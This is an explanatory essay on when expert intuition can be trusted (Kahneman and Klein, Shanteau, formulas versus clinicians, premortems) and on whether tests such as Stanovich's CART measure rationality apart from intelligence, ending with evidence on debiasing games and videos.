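| Experts performed well | Experts performed poorly | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors | Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists | Nurses |
| Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians | Stockbrokers | Physicians |
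| Chess masters, test pilots | Court judges | Auditors |
| Accountants, insurance analysts, photo interpreters | College admissions officers, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | |

Most of the experts who did well judge things that follow stable rules or stay the same while someone examines them, while most of those who did poorly predict what people will do. Shanteau's explanation includes both conditions from Kahneman and Klein's joint paper and adds that experts do better when what they judge doesn't change.

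Kahneman and Klein think the third column is closer to the norm than the other two. They use the term "fractionated expertise" for having real skill at some tasks of a profession and little or none at others. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid bills but poor at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. A financial analyst may judge well whether a company will sell its products but have no idea whether its shares are underpriced, because other investors know about the products too.

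Dalgleish (2010), in *Expertise of Court Judges*, likewise argues that researchers should assess expertise task by task. This seems right, and it makes Shanteau's lists less useful than they look, because a list that puts a whole profession in one column doesn't help a client decide which of a judge's opinions to trust. Court judges probably recognize a familiar legal argument quickly and well, even if they are bad at predicting who will commit another crime.

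Kahneman and Klein worried about different kinds of fractionation. Klein was interested in experts who do their usual job in an unfamiliar situation, such as firefighters facing a fire in a skyscraper with unexpected damage. He thought real experts often recognize when something is new. Kahneman was more interested in professionals who move from a task they have mastered to one they have not, without noticing the difference. A psychotherapist, for instance, gets frequent feedback on how a patient responds during a session but little on how the patient fares years later. Success in judging a patient's immediate responses can make the therapist overconfident about predicting long-term outcomes.

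### Why confidence is a poor guide

An intuition that comes from skill can feel the same as one that comes from a misleading shortcut, so people don't always feel unsure when their intuition is unreliable. Kahneman and Klein say that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, rather than on how good it is. For example, three favourable reports on a job applicant inspire more confidence than one, even if all three writers relied on the same conversation.

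Another of their examples concerns Julie, a student about to graduate from college who could read fluently at the age of four. People asked to guess her average grade tend to choose one as impressive as her early reading. Suppose that grades average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, that Julie's reading was two standard deviations above average, and that early reading and college grades correlate 0.3. A grade as far above average as her reading would be 3.0 + 2 × 0.4 = 3.8. The best prediction is only 3.0 + 0.3 × 2 × 0.4 = 3.24, because most children who read very early don't become equally exceptional students. Yet the guess of 3.8 comes to mind at once and doesn't feel wrong.

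The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to overconfidence than those Kahneman studied. Weather forecasters and engineers often refuse to give opinions outside their speciality, perhaps because they get clear feedback and suffer when they are wrong. In finance, by contrast, someone who has made a few profitable guesses may mistake luck for skill. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise people to ignore how confident an expert sounds, and to ask whether the environment is predictable and whether the expert has had a chance to learn it.

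### When a formula should replace the expert

In Meehl's research and the studies that followed it, formulas often predicted better than clinicians. Kahneman and Klein think the formulas did better because the cues were weak, and people have difficulty finding weak cues and using them consistently. They don't conclude that clinicians are incompetent, and they know of no study in which clinicians missed an obvious, highly reliable cue that the formula used.

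Weak cues are hard to learn from experience. Suppose a sign appears in 90 per cent of patients who will relapse and 10 per cent of those who won't. A researcher would need fewer than ten patients of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. If the sign appears in 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other, the researcher would need about 390 of each. A therapist relying on memory is very unlikely to notice such a difference, but a computer with good records can find it and apply it to every patient.

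Formulas also do better when validity is very high, because people's attention wanders. Automatic trains at airports are an example. So experts can compete in the middle range, where cues are strong enough for people to learn but too varied or too hard to measure for a machine to use.

To build a formula, designers need to know which facts matter, have a reliable measure of the outcome, and collect many similar cases. The benefits must also justify the cost, and the world must not change so much that the formula goes out of date. Loan applications meet these conditions well. Kahneman and Klein report that replacing loan officers with formulas made decisions faster, cheaper and less subject to prejudice about race or sex.

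Fires have been less suited to formulas. At a plastics factory, one of Klein's commanders ordered his crew off a roof because it felt spongy, and concluded that the fire was burning directly below. Inexperienced firefighters think all roofs feel spongy. A formula can use this cue only if someone with the commander's experience first reports it, or if someone invents an instrument that detects it.

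Kahneman and Klein also agree that people should supervise any formula that replaces human judgement, in case circumstances change. Such supervision is difficult because people become less vigilant when a machine is in charge.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

Both men recommend a technique of Klein's called the premortem. A team about to adopt a plan imagines that the plan has gone ahead and ended in disaster. Everyone spends two minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then each person in turn, starting with the leader, reads out a reason.

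A premortem makes it easier to criticize a plan that the leader supports. Someone who raises doubts in an ordinary meeting may seem disloyal, but in a premortem people show how clever they are by thinking of a problem nobody else has noticed. There is also some evidence that people think of more criticisms when told that an outcome is certain than when asked what might happen.

Kahneman and Klein cite no trial in which teams that held premortems did better than teams that didn't, and thinking of more criticisms may not lead to better decisions. In a later interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman guessed that a premortem would rarely cause a team to abandon its plan but would often lead to useful changes. Because a premortem takes only a few minutes, even a small benefit would make it worthwhile.

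### What they still disagreed about

The two men said their sharpest differences were emotional. Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident experts proved wrong, and Klein enjoyed stories in which bureaucratic procedures failed. At the end of their work together, Klein still recoiled from the word "bias". They agreed that Kahneman's tradition pays too little attention to skill and Klein's too little to predictable errors.

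Klein's tradition has always studied failures as well as successes. It took shape after the American warship *Vincennes* mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and the navy began to fund research on decisions under stress. But its researchers distrust general rules for complex situations. When an organization resists a formula or a formal procedure, Kahneman usually sees the resistance as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein sees it as a reason to doubt the procedure.

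The interview made the practical consequences of this difference clearer. Klein accepted that most business decisions are not made in a high-validity environment, but thought there was enough structure for executives to learn something from their intuitions. Kahneman was more suspicious of intuition when a problem was unusual. He advised executives to postpone intuition until they had collected the facts, because an early guess at a company's price, for example, would anchor their later judgment. Klein worried that methods for preventing errors could also prevent insights.

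Their positions were closer than these remarks suggest. Klein said that people should not simply trust a gut feeling but should treat it as one piece of information and examine it. Kahneman accepted that people have to follow their intuition when there is no time for anything else.

They also disagreed about checklists. Klein approved of them for repetitive tasks such as preparing a plane for take-off, but argued that in ambiguous situations it takes expertise to know whether an item applies. Kahneman thought people need checklists most in such situations, to keep them from becoming overconfident.

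Larrick and Feiler describe a medical experiment by Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman that gives Klein some support. Doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs, from written lists of every visible sign, or from a list followed by the photograph. Trainee doctors were more accurate when they read the list first. Dermatologists and family doctors were less accurate with the list, presumably because it drew their attention to signs they would have known to ignore.

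But Kahneman had in mind a checklist for examining where each number came from, whether several sources were really independent, and whether the leader's opinion had influenced everyone else. These questions don't help a dermatologist decide where to look. They seem most useful for decisions such as buying a company, which few executives make often enough to develop intuition like a dermatologist's.

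### Can anyone judge validity in advance?

In their joint paper, Kahneman and Klein advise people to look at the environment before trusting an expert. This advice is only useful if people can judge the environment without already knowing how well experts perform in it. Otherwise the argument is circular, because they would be inferring the environment's low validity from the same expert failures that low validity is meant to explain.

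Researchers sometimes have an independent reason to expect low validity, as with share prices. They can also fit a formula to past cases. If the formula predicts new cases well, the environment must contain useful cues, regardless of how well the experts predict. If it predicts poorly, the environment may still contain useful cues, because the formula may lack the right information. Before Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's study, a formula based on the published signs of infection would have missed some of the signs that nurses used.

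Kahneman and Klein's argument about political forecasting is nearly circular. They admit that nobody knew in advance how Tetlock's study would turn out. They then take the experts' failure to do better than newspaper readers as a sign that the problem lies in the environment, and call long-term political forecasting "simply impossible". They ask how anyone could have foreseen the history of the twentieth century, which would have been very different if the embryos that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

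This verdict is too strong for political forecasting in general. Statistical models did much better than Tetlock's experts, and the best foxes' forecasts accounted for some of the variation in outcomes. Neither would be possible if validity were zero. The experts' poor performance could also have come from a lack of clear feedback, which is Kahneman and Klein's second condition. Their verdict is more plausible for forecasts decades ahead, and the example of the three dictators supports it only for those. Even then, some things are easier to foresee than others. In 1900 it was a fair guess that there would be more people and more machines by 1940, though nobody could have named that year's leaders.

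The second condition may need revision too. Kahneman and Klein ask for rapid and unequivocal feedback, which suggests that it should be enough to learn the outcome right after each judgement. But Karelaia and Hogarth found that this kind of feedback did not help. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond, in the same 1993 book as Klein's chapter, reports that people learn slowly this way when there are several uncertain cues. Outcomes may be enough for people to learn a strong cue, but they need help to learn a set of weak ones.

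### A psychologist, a philosopher and an economist

A psychologist meeting a new client may have to judge whether the client will be well in a year. Formulas have succeeded at similar tasks, which suggests that some useful cues exist, but they are mostly weak. Many clients leave without the psychologist ever learning how they fared, and those who come back are not typical. The psychologist's intuition about this therefore deserves little trust, even after 20 years' experience. The same psychologist's sense that the client has just become upset deserves much more trust, because the next few minutes will often confirm or correct it.

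A philosopher's judgement about a new moral dilemma has a more basic problem, because validity is a link between cues and outcomes, and a verdict on a trolley case has no outcome that anyone can check. Colleagues do give feedback, often quickly, but the philosopher learns from it what other philosophers think, and their agreement will strengthen any mistake they share. Such intuitions may still be true, but they lack the usual reason for trusting an expert's intuition. Philosophers are better placed to judge whether an argument is logically valid, since a colleague can show that it isn't by describing a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion false.

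An economist who forecasts whether there will be a recession in two years eventually learns if the forecast was right, but an American economist who started work at the beginning of 1990 had seen only four recessions by the end of 2020, one of which began with a pandemic. Four would be too few to learn subtle warning signs from, even if the signs were fairly reliable. A formula can also use older recessions and those of other countries, but the more of these it includes, the less similar the cases become.

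## Tests that try to separate rationality from intelligence

Kahneman and Klein explain how to decide whether to trust an expert's intuition about one kind of case. Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, has spent decades studying whether some people are more rational than others across many kinds of problem, and whether an intelligence test would identify them. If rationality is a separate skill that people can learn, a test of it would be the natural way to check whether training reduces bias in general. But if it is mostly the same thing as intelligence, a high score from a philosopher or an economist would be weak evidence that their training had improved their reasoning.

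### Thinking that intelligence tests leave out

In *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich and West (2014) argue that intelligence tests leave out part of thinking itself. Critics usually complain that the tests ignore empathy, morality or social skill, which in Stanovich and West's view concedes too much because it assumes that the tests cover thinking. They define rationality as acting in the way that best serves one's goals (instrumental rationality) and holding beliefs that fit the evidence (epistemic rationality). Standard intelligence tests don't measure whether people's choices change with the wording of a question, or whether their confidence matches their knowledge.

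The journalist Wray Herbert gives an example of the problems Stanovich has in mind. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. Most people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married. Working through both possibilities takes little brainpower, but people have to think of doing it.

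In 1993 Stanovich coined the word "dysrationalia" for irrational thinking in people of adequate intelligence. This can be common only if intelligence predicts rationality poorly. Stanovich and West report that among university students, scores on many tasks of probabilistic and scientific reasoning correlate only about 0.20 to 0.35 with intelligence.

Some biases seem even less related to intelligence when each person sees only one version of a problem. For example, Stanovich and West found that the framing effect in such tests was about as large among more intelligent people as among less intelligent ones. When the same person sees both versions, intelligent people are more likely to notice the connection and answer consistently. People outside the laboratory usually see only one version of a problem, so the single-version tests may be more realistic.

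### Capacity, disposition and mindware

Stanovich explains these results with a model that divides the mind into three parts. The autonomous mind supplies quick, automatic answers, such as 10 cents in the bat-and-ball problem. The algorithmic mind is the capacity to hold back such an answer and work out a better one, which takes attention and working memory. The reflective mind is the disposition to use that capacity. Intelligence tests measure the capacity with problems that obviously need effort, so they are less informative about who would make the effort unprompted.

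All three draw on mindware, the learned rules and knowledge that rational thinking needs. Tillema, Bouwmeester and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric properties of the short-form CART*, illustrate this with a patient who enters hospital with anxiety and then develops chest pain. The obvious explanation is anxiety. To check it, a doctor has to know that heart and lung conditions also cause chest pain, resist the obvious explanation for long enough to test the others, and know how to test them.

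Mindware can also do harm. Stanovich calls beliefs such as astrology "contaminated mindware", because someone who reasons carefully from them will still go wrong. By contrast, a rule that someone has practised enough can become automatic, so that the right answer comes to mind first and there is no wrong intuition to override. This may partly explain why, in a 2018 experiment, people with more cognitive ability were more likely to give correct answers without deliberating.

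On this model, training could improve reasoning by adding mindware or by making people more inclined to reflect. There is good evidence that training can add mindware, including from the short statistics lessons that Nisbett's group gave, but much less that it makes people more reflective. Stanovich told the John Templeton Foundation, which funded his work on a rationality test, that some components of rationality are probably trainable. He said it was "unknown and uninvestigated" how far anyone could train a general attitude of open-mindedness.

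### A test with twenty parts

In their 2016 book *The Rationality Quotient*, Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak introduced the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART). It has 20 subtests, plus four questionnaires about thinking dispositions that don't count towards the score. The table shows some of the subtests and their correlations with intelligence, which Stanovich gave in an interview with Hale (2016), in *Rationality Quotient*.

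| Subtest | What it measures | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic reasoning | Use of base rates, sample size and regression to the mean | about 0.50 or higher |
| Reflection versus intuition | Problems like the bat and ball | about 0.50 or higher |
| Knowledge calibration | Overconfidence | 0.38 |
| Argument evaluation | Judging arguments apart from one's own opinion | 0.38 |
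| Conspiracy beliefs | Contaminated mindware | 0.34 |
| Framing | Giving the same answer to differently worded problems | 0.28 |
| Expected value | Choosing the better gamble | 0.21 |
| Temporal discounting | Waiting for a larger sum of money | 0.06 |

The probability questions include one on guessing the outcomes of a biased coin. If the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, someone who always guesses heads will be right 70 per cent of the time. Many people instead guess heads on 70 per cent of tosses and tails on the rest, so they will be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of the time.

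Notes on the book on the blog Scattered Thoughts describe how the subtests are scored. Many probability questions require only the right rough size or direction, not the exact figure. The overconfidence score is a person's average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers, so someone who is 75 per cent sure on average and right 60 per cent of the time is overconfident by 15 points. For framing, people answer two versions of a problem at different times and are scored on whether their answers agree. The argument evaluation score depends on how closely people's ratings of arguments follow their prior beliefs. The blog's author objects that people might reasonably base their beliefs on the arguments they find convincing, in which case their ratings and beliefs should be related.

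Stanovich and colleagues gave the full test, which takes up to three hours, to 350 paid volunteers in a laboratory and 397 people online. They gave a shorter form, which takes up to two hours, to 372 university students. The short form correlates 0.97 with the full one, but that figure is inflated because the short form is made up of parts of the full one.

The test's reliability is uneven. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people rather than luck or a passing mood. The probabilistic reasoning subtest scored 0.75 and the scientific reasoning subtest 0.67, both rather low for judging an individual. Stanovich and colleagues reply that each of these subtests combines several skills, so people who do well on one question needn't do well on the next. They don't expect rationality to have a single general factor of the kind intelligence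 has, because learning to use base rates won't make someone more patient about money.

That reply creates a different problem, because if a subtest combines unrelated skills, two people can get the same total for different reasons. Tillema and colleagues gave a Dutch translation of the short form to 185 first-year engineering students and checked whether the questions within each of its 12 subtests measured the same thing. All the questions did in two subtests, and some did in three. No group of questions formed a usable scale in the other seven. These students may have been a poor sample, since they complained that the questions were repetitive and left a fifth of them blank on average. Still, someone using the test to evaluate a course would be wise to look at answers to individual questions as well as the totals.

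### How small correlations become a large one

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.30 corresponds to 9 per cent. If intelligence correlates 0.30 with a rational-thinking task and both follow a bell curve, someone with an IQ of 115, one standard deviation above average, has about a 38 per cent chance of being below average on the task, compared with 50 per cent if there were no correlation.

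Most of these correlations are too low, however, because luck in either test hides part of the relationship. Researchers can estimate what the correlation would be without it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

One of the rationality tasks in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) used problems like that of Linda, whose description makes her sound like a feminist activist. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Scores on this task correlated 0.39 with scores on Raven's matrices, a standard intelligence test in which people complete patterns. The reliabilities of the two tests were 0.69 and 0.81, so correcting for measurement error raises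 the correlation to 0.39 / √(0.69 × 0.81) = 0.52 and the shared variation from 15 to 27 per cent.

University samples also make the relationship look weaker, because students differ less in intelligence than people in general. If intelligence varies one and a half times as much in the whole population as among the students, a correlation of 0.35 among students corresponds to about 0.49 in the population. Stanovich and West accept both corrections, but say the corrected correlations are still low enough for many intelligent people to be irrational.

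Adding tasks together has a bigger effect. Suppose 20 tasks each correlate 0.30 with intelligence and 0.20 with one another. Their total will correlate (20 × 0.30) / √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.20) = 0.61 with intelligence, because variation specific to each task largely averages out while whatever the tasks share with intelligence accumulates. Intelligence can therefore be a poor predictor of each bias and a good predictor of the total.

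That is roughly what happened with the CART. Its total score correlated 0.695 with a short test of vocabulary and verbal analogies. The short form correlated 0.50 with ability.

### Ritchie's objection

The psychologist Stuart Ritchie (2017), in *Review of: The Rationality Quotient*, focused on the correlation of 0.695. Stanovich had long described rationality as something intelligence tests miss, yet scores on this rationality test correlated with intelligence almost as strongly as one would expect from another intelligence test. Ritchie mistakenly says at one point that the two shared over two thirds of their variance, but he gives the correct figure of nearly half in the same sentence (0.695² is 0.48). He is probably right that the overlap would be larger with a fuller intelligence test and a correction for unreliability. If both tests had a reliability of 0.85, for instance, the corrected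 correlation would be about 0.82.

Ritchie's main complaint was that the book didn't test for incremental validity, meaning whether rationality scores predict anything important that intelligence scores don't. Without such a check, researchers risk the jangle fallacy, assuming that two tests measure different things because they have different names. He still thought the book helped the field by collecting the tasks in one place, and accepted that some clever people's mistakes may come from poor rationality.

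Stanovich had already said in the interview with Hale that he wanted to measure rational thinking because it is important in its own right, not to build a better intelligence test or improve on the predictions of existing ones. According to Scattered Thoughts, the book also says that its authors would be happy if the CART turned out to measure only intelligence, since people might find it more obviously useful than a test of obscure words. They add that reading comprehension correlates 0.6 to 0.7 with intelligence, yet nobody thinks dyslexia is a useless concept.

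The comparison with reading is a fair argument that a test can be useful even if it correlates strongly with intelligence. A teacher who wants to know whether pupils can read should test their reading, and someone who wants to know whether a doctor neglects base rates should test the doctor on base rates. But the comparison doesn't justify the claim Ritchie criticised, that rationality is a large gap in intelligence testing.

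Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, treat intelligence as one component of rationality, which also includes thinking dispositions. On this view, a high correlation between intelligence and rationality is expected. This position is more defensible than the earlier emphasis on how little the two have in common, but it makes it more important to show that the other components exist and affect what people do.

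A twin study has since strengthened Ritchie's case. Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, reports that the ability to make rational decisions was very closely tied to general intelligence, so irrationality might be little more than another sign of low intelligence. But shared genetic roots wouldn't make rationality unteachable. Genes also influence how easily children learn to read, yet nearly all children need lessons to learn it.

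### Four rationality tasks in Atlanta

Burgoyne and colleagues tried to measure the overlap between rationality and intelligence without distortion from unreliable tests. They gave 14 tasks to 331 people aged 18 to 35 from the Georgia Institute of Technology and the surrounding city, about half of whom had never been to college. Ten tasks measured cognitive abilities, such as completing patterns, remembering letters while doing arithmetic, and ignoring distractions, and the other four measured rationality. The researchers then estimated latent variables, which capture what several tasks have in common and leave out chance and whatever is peculiar to each task.

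The latent variables for rationality and general intelligence correlated 0.54, so they shared 29 per cent of their variation. This correlation is far enough below 1 to show that the rationality tasks measured something besides intelligence. The tasks also still shared some variation with one another after the researchers removed the influence of general intelligence.

This common element may be narrower than rationality. Burgoyne and colleagues left out one of the four tasks, a set of problems about medical tests, because people who did better on everything else did worse on it. The scoring may explain this. In one problem, the right answer was 67 per cent and the typical mistake was 99.5. Someone who understood the problem well enough to make that mistake was 32.5 points off, while someone who had no idea and guessed 50 per cent was 17 points off.

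Of the remaining three, the card-selection task contributed little because people solved an average of only 0.74 of its ten problems. The other two were the problems like Linda's and a task in which a description of someone sounds typical of a small minority of the group. For example, if a person chosen at random from 996 women and 4 men sounds stereotypically male, that person is still probably a woman. Both tasks require people to resist a stereotype, and scores on the two correlate at about 0.87 after correction for unreliability. So the study shows that resisting stereotypes in probability problems is distinct from general intelligence, but not that rationality as a whole is. Burgoyne and colleagues say that a more comprehensive set of tasks might give different results.

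Attention control may help explain why intelligence and rationality overlap. In the same study, people who were better at controlling their attention did better on the rationality tasks. Attention control accounted for all of the link between rationality and working memory, but only part of the link between rationality and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This fits Stanovich's idea that people have to suppress a tempting answer, although a better measure of attention might explain more or less of the overlap.

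### Predicting what happens to people

An older test, the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery, provides a partial answer to Ritchie's question about prediction. Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues published it in 2007. It covers some of the same topics as the CART, including framing, overconfidence and sunk costs. Test-takers also apply stated rules for choosing between products and estimate how many of their peers would approve of various acts. The CART has no equivalent of this last task because Stanovich's model doesn't include judging social norms.

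The battery overlaps with intelligence about as much as the CART does. Burgoyne and colleagues report that its scores correlated 0.61 with Raven's matrices and 0.50 with reading comprehension. But people with low scores also reported more bad outcomes in their lives, even after adjustment for fluid intelligence. A later study found that bankruptcy, among other outcomes, was more common in people with low scores. Teenagers with low scores on a similar test were more likely to be delinquent.

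These studies provide better evidence of incremental validity than anything in the CART book, but they don't prove that poor decisions caused the trouble. Someone who went bankrupt may have started with less money or education. People also reported their own outcomes. The CART book has a table linking each subtest to real life, but Stanovich explained to Hale that some of those links are only cases in which researchers have seen a similar error outside the laboratory. Such cases show that the error is harmful, but they don't show that a person's test score predicts who will make it.

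The Cognitive Reflection Test is much shorter and far more widely used. *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* (Thomson and Oppenheimer, 2016) cites a 2011 study by Toplak, West and Stanovich in which the test predicted performance on 15 rational-thinking tasks better than intelligence measures did. Toplak and colleagues suggested that this was because the test measures how much people actually think about a problem, rather than how well they can think when they try.

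But the questions also require arithmetic, and scores correlate between 0.31 and 0.51 with numeracy, the ability to work with numbers. To separate numeracy from the ability to resist a tempting answer, Sinayev and Peters distinguished the tempting wrong answer, such as 10 cents, from all other wrong answers. Someone who says 20 cents has resisted the temptation but got the sum wrong. They found that numeracy accounted for the test's ability to predict good decisions, and resisting the tempting answer added nothing. *Slower is not always better* also argues, based on response times, that a reluctance to think plays only a limited role in the test. These results weaken the case for treating a high reflection score as evidence of a reflective character, as studies of philosophers often do.

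The test's scores are also harder to interpret now that many people have seen its questions. Thomson and Oppenheimer gave it to 200 people who take part in online studies for money, and 72 per cent had seen at least one question before. They averaged 1.90 correct answers, compared with 1.29 for the rest. Thomson and Oppenheimer conclude that exposure had inflated their scores, but Meyer and colleagues found that repetition barely raises scores, which suggests otherwise. Perhaps people who do many online studies are better at such problems, or some of them had met the questions in a book that explained the answers. Either way, it is risky to compare people who know the test with people who don't. Thomson and Oppenheimer's replacement, the CRT-2, uses trick questions that need little arithmetic. It was less familiar to the people they tested, though 17 to 29 per cent already knew one of its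 questions.

### Open-mindedness and the biases that ability barely predicts

If the reflective mind is real, people's thinking dispositions should predict their reasoning even after allowing for intelligence. The most studied disposition is actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to consider other opinions and evidence against one's own. Researchers measure it by asking people whether they agree with statements like "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs". Stanovich and Toplak report that people with high scores do better on many bias tasks, often even after adjusting for cognitive ability, and are less likely to be superstitious.

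The size of this advantage varies. In a 2008 study that Burgoyne and colleagues cite, thinking dispositions accounted for 3 per cent of the variation in rationality beyond what SAT scores explained. In the CART data, open-mindedness predicted the total score better than the SAT did. That comparison is doubtful, because people reported their own SAT scores and about half of the online group gave none.

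The questionnaires have a weakness too. Stanovich and Toplak noticed that some versions made religious people look extremely closed-minded. They suspected that religious people read "belief" as belief in God, while secular people think of something easier to give up, such as a preference for one supermarket. When other researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation between open-mindedness and religious belief weakened from −0.42 to −0.20. Stanovich and Toplak admit they might have spotted the problem sooner if they hadn't been secular.

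More surprisingly, people who score high on open-mindedness are no better at avoiding myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence in favour of what one already thinks, even though avoiding it is close to the definition of open-mindedness. Intelligence doesn't help much either. Stanovich and West describe myside bias as virtually independent of intelligence among university students, though the CART's measure of it correlated 0.38 with ability in a more varied group. The samples or the tasks may explain the difference. People taking the CART are told to judge the quality of an argument apart from their own opinion, and more intelligent people may be better at following that instruction than at thinking of it themselves.

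The bias blind spot is the belief that one is less biased than other people. In 2012, West, Meserve and Stanovich published a study testing whether cognitive ability protects people from it. Students rated how prone they and others were to a range of well-known biases. Those with higher cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as other students', and often slightly larger. Students who saw themselves as less biased did no better on the bias tasks, so their performance did not justify the belief.

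Education doesn't seem to remove the blind spot. *Bias in bias recognition* found that people thought existing beliefs and social prejudices influenced others more than themselves, whatever their level of education. Research experience may even make the blind spot worse. In *Biases in ecological research*, scientists judged the risk of bias to be much lower in their own studies than in other studies in their field, and the gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among early-career scientists. Some senior scientists may be more careful, but most of them can't be much better than their field. Older scientists may also have heard less about bias during their training, which could partly explain the larger gap.

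Makay (2019) points out in *Book Review* that the CART doesn't measure the bias blind spot, even though this bias is important. A person could get an excellent score and still be sure that only other people are biased.

### Scores by education and profession

Students in later years of university scored significantly higher on the CART than those in earlier years. If degrees teach mindware, that would explain the difference, but nobody retested the same students, so drop-outs or age could also explain it.

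Nobody seems to have published a comparison of trained economists, philosophers or psychologists with other graduates on either the CART or the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery. The evidence on these professions comes from the reflection test and from tasks that researchers chose for particular studies. Philosophers do well on the reflection test, but philosophy students already do well in their first week. *“Dysrationalia” Among University Students* describes the CART as too cumbersome for most research, so researchers tend to assemble their own sets of tasks, which makes scores hard to compare across studies.

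Even if someone tested the three professions, the results would be hard to interpret. The CART has a subtest on financial literacy, which would favour economists. Many of its problems come from famous experiments, so a psychologist would recognize the Linda problem and the card-selection task from a textbook. Stanovich and colleagues argue that coaching people for most parts of the test would also make them more rational. This is plausible if they learn why base rates matter, but much less so if they only remember the answer to a particular puzzle.

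Scattered Thoughts raises a related doubt about the CART. People with the relevant education can easily tell which principle most of the questions are testing, but real-life decisions seldom make the principle obvious. The test is meant to measure what people typically do, but for trained people it probably measures the best they can do.

Attridge and Inglis provide a small piece of evidence about dispositions. They asked their sixth-formers in England twice over a year how much they enjoyed effortful thinking. Mathematics and literature students gave similar answers, and neither group's answers changed.

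### Games and videos against bias

Evidence about degrees is lacking, but a growing number of experiments test short programmes. In the best-known, published by Carey Morewedge and colleagues in 2015, adults played a computer game or watched a video about several biases, including the blind spot and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks. The game let people make the errors themselves and then gave them personal feedback. It reduced the biases by at least 32 per cent immediately afterwards and by at least 24 per cent two months or more later. The video reduced them by about 19 per cent at both points.

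Other games have had similar effects. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found 12 studies that retested people at least two weeks after training, which nearly always used games or videos. Most found that games still had an effect and worked better than videos. In one study, a game reduced confirmation bias for at least eight weeks, while a professionally made video had no effect. Practice and feedback probably explain some of the difference.

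Several of these games also reduced the bias blind spot. So a bias can be unrelated to intelligence and still respond to teaching, as one would expect if people lack a piece of knowledge rather than the capacity to use it. But trained people can lower their measured blind spot simply by rating themselves as more biased than before, and a game that has just shown them their mistakes makes it clear that this is the expected answer. They might be no more willing to doubt themselves in an argument.

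Even shorter lessons can raise reflection scores. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* describes one by Isler and colleagues in which people answered three trick questions, read why the tempting answers were wrong and wrote down what they had learned. They then did better on the CRT-2. But the lesson ended with an instruction to rely on reflection in the next task, and they took the test straight away. The lesson may have made them more careful for a few minutes without changing their general disposition to reflect.

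Korteling and colleagues counted a study as a test of transfer only if it secretly measured people's behaviour in a realistic setting away from the training. This excluded tests with new questions of a familiar kind. Only one study qualified, a 2019 experiment by Anne-Laure Sellier and colleagues. Business students played one of the games from Morewedge's research either before or after they worked on a case in an ordinary class. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, and nobody told the students it was connected to the game. Those who had already played the game, up to 52 days earlier, were 19 per cent less likely than the others to choose the solution that confirmation bias favours.

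This is the best evidence so far that a short lesson can reduce a bias when nothing reminds people of it. But it is one study of one bias and one decision, and the timing of the students' classes, not random assignment, determined who was trained first. Korteling and colleagues conclude that there isn't yet enough evidence that such programmes substantially improve real-life decisions.
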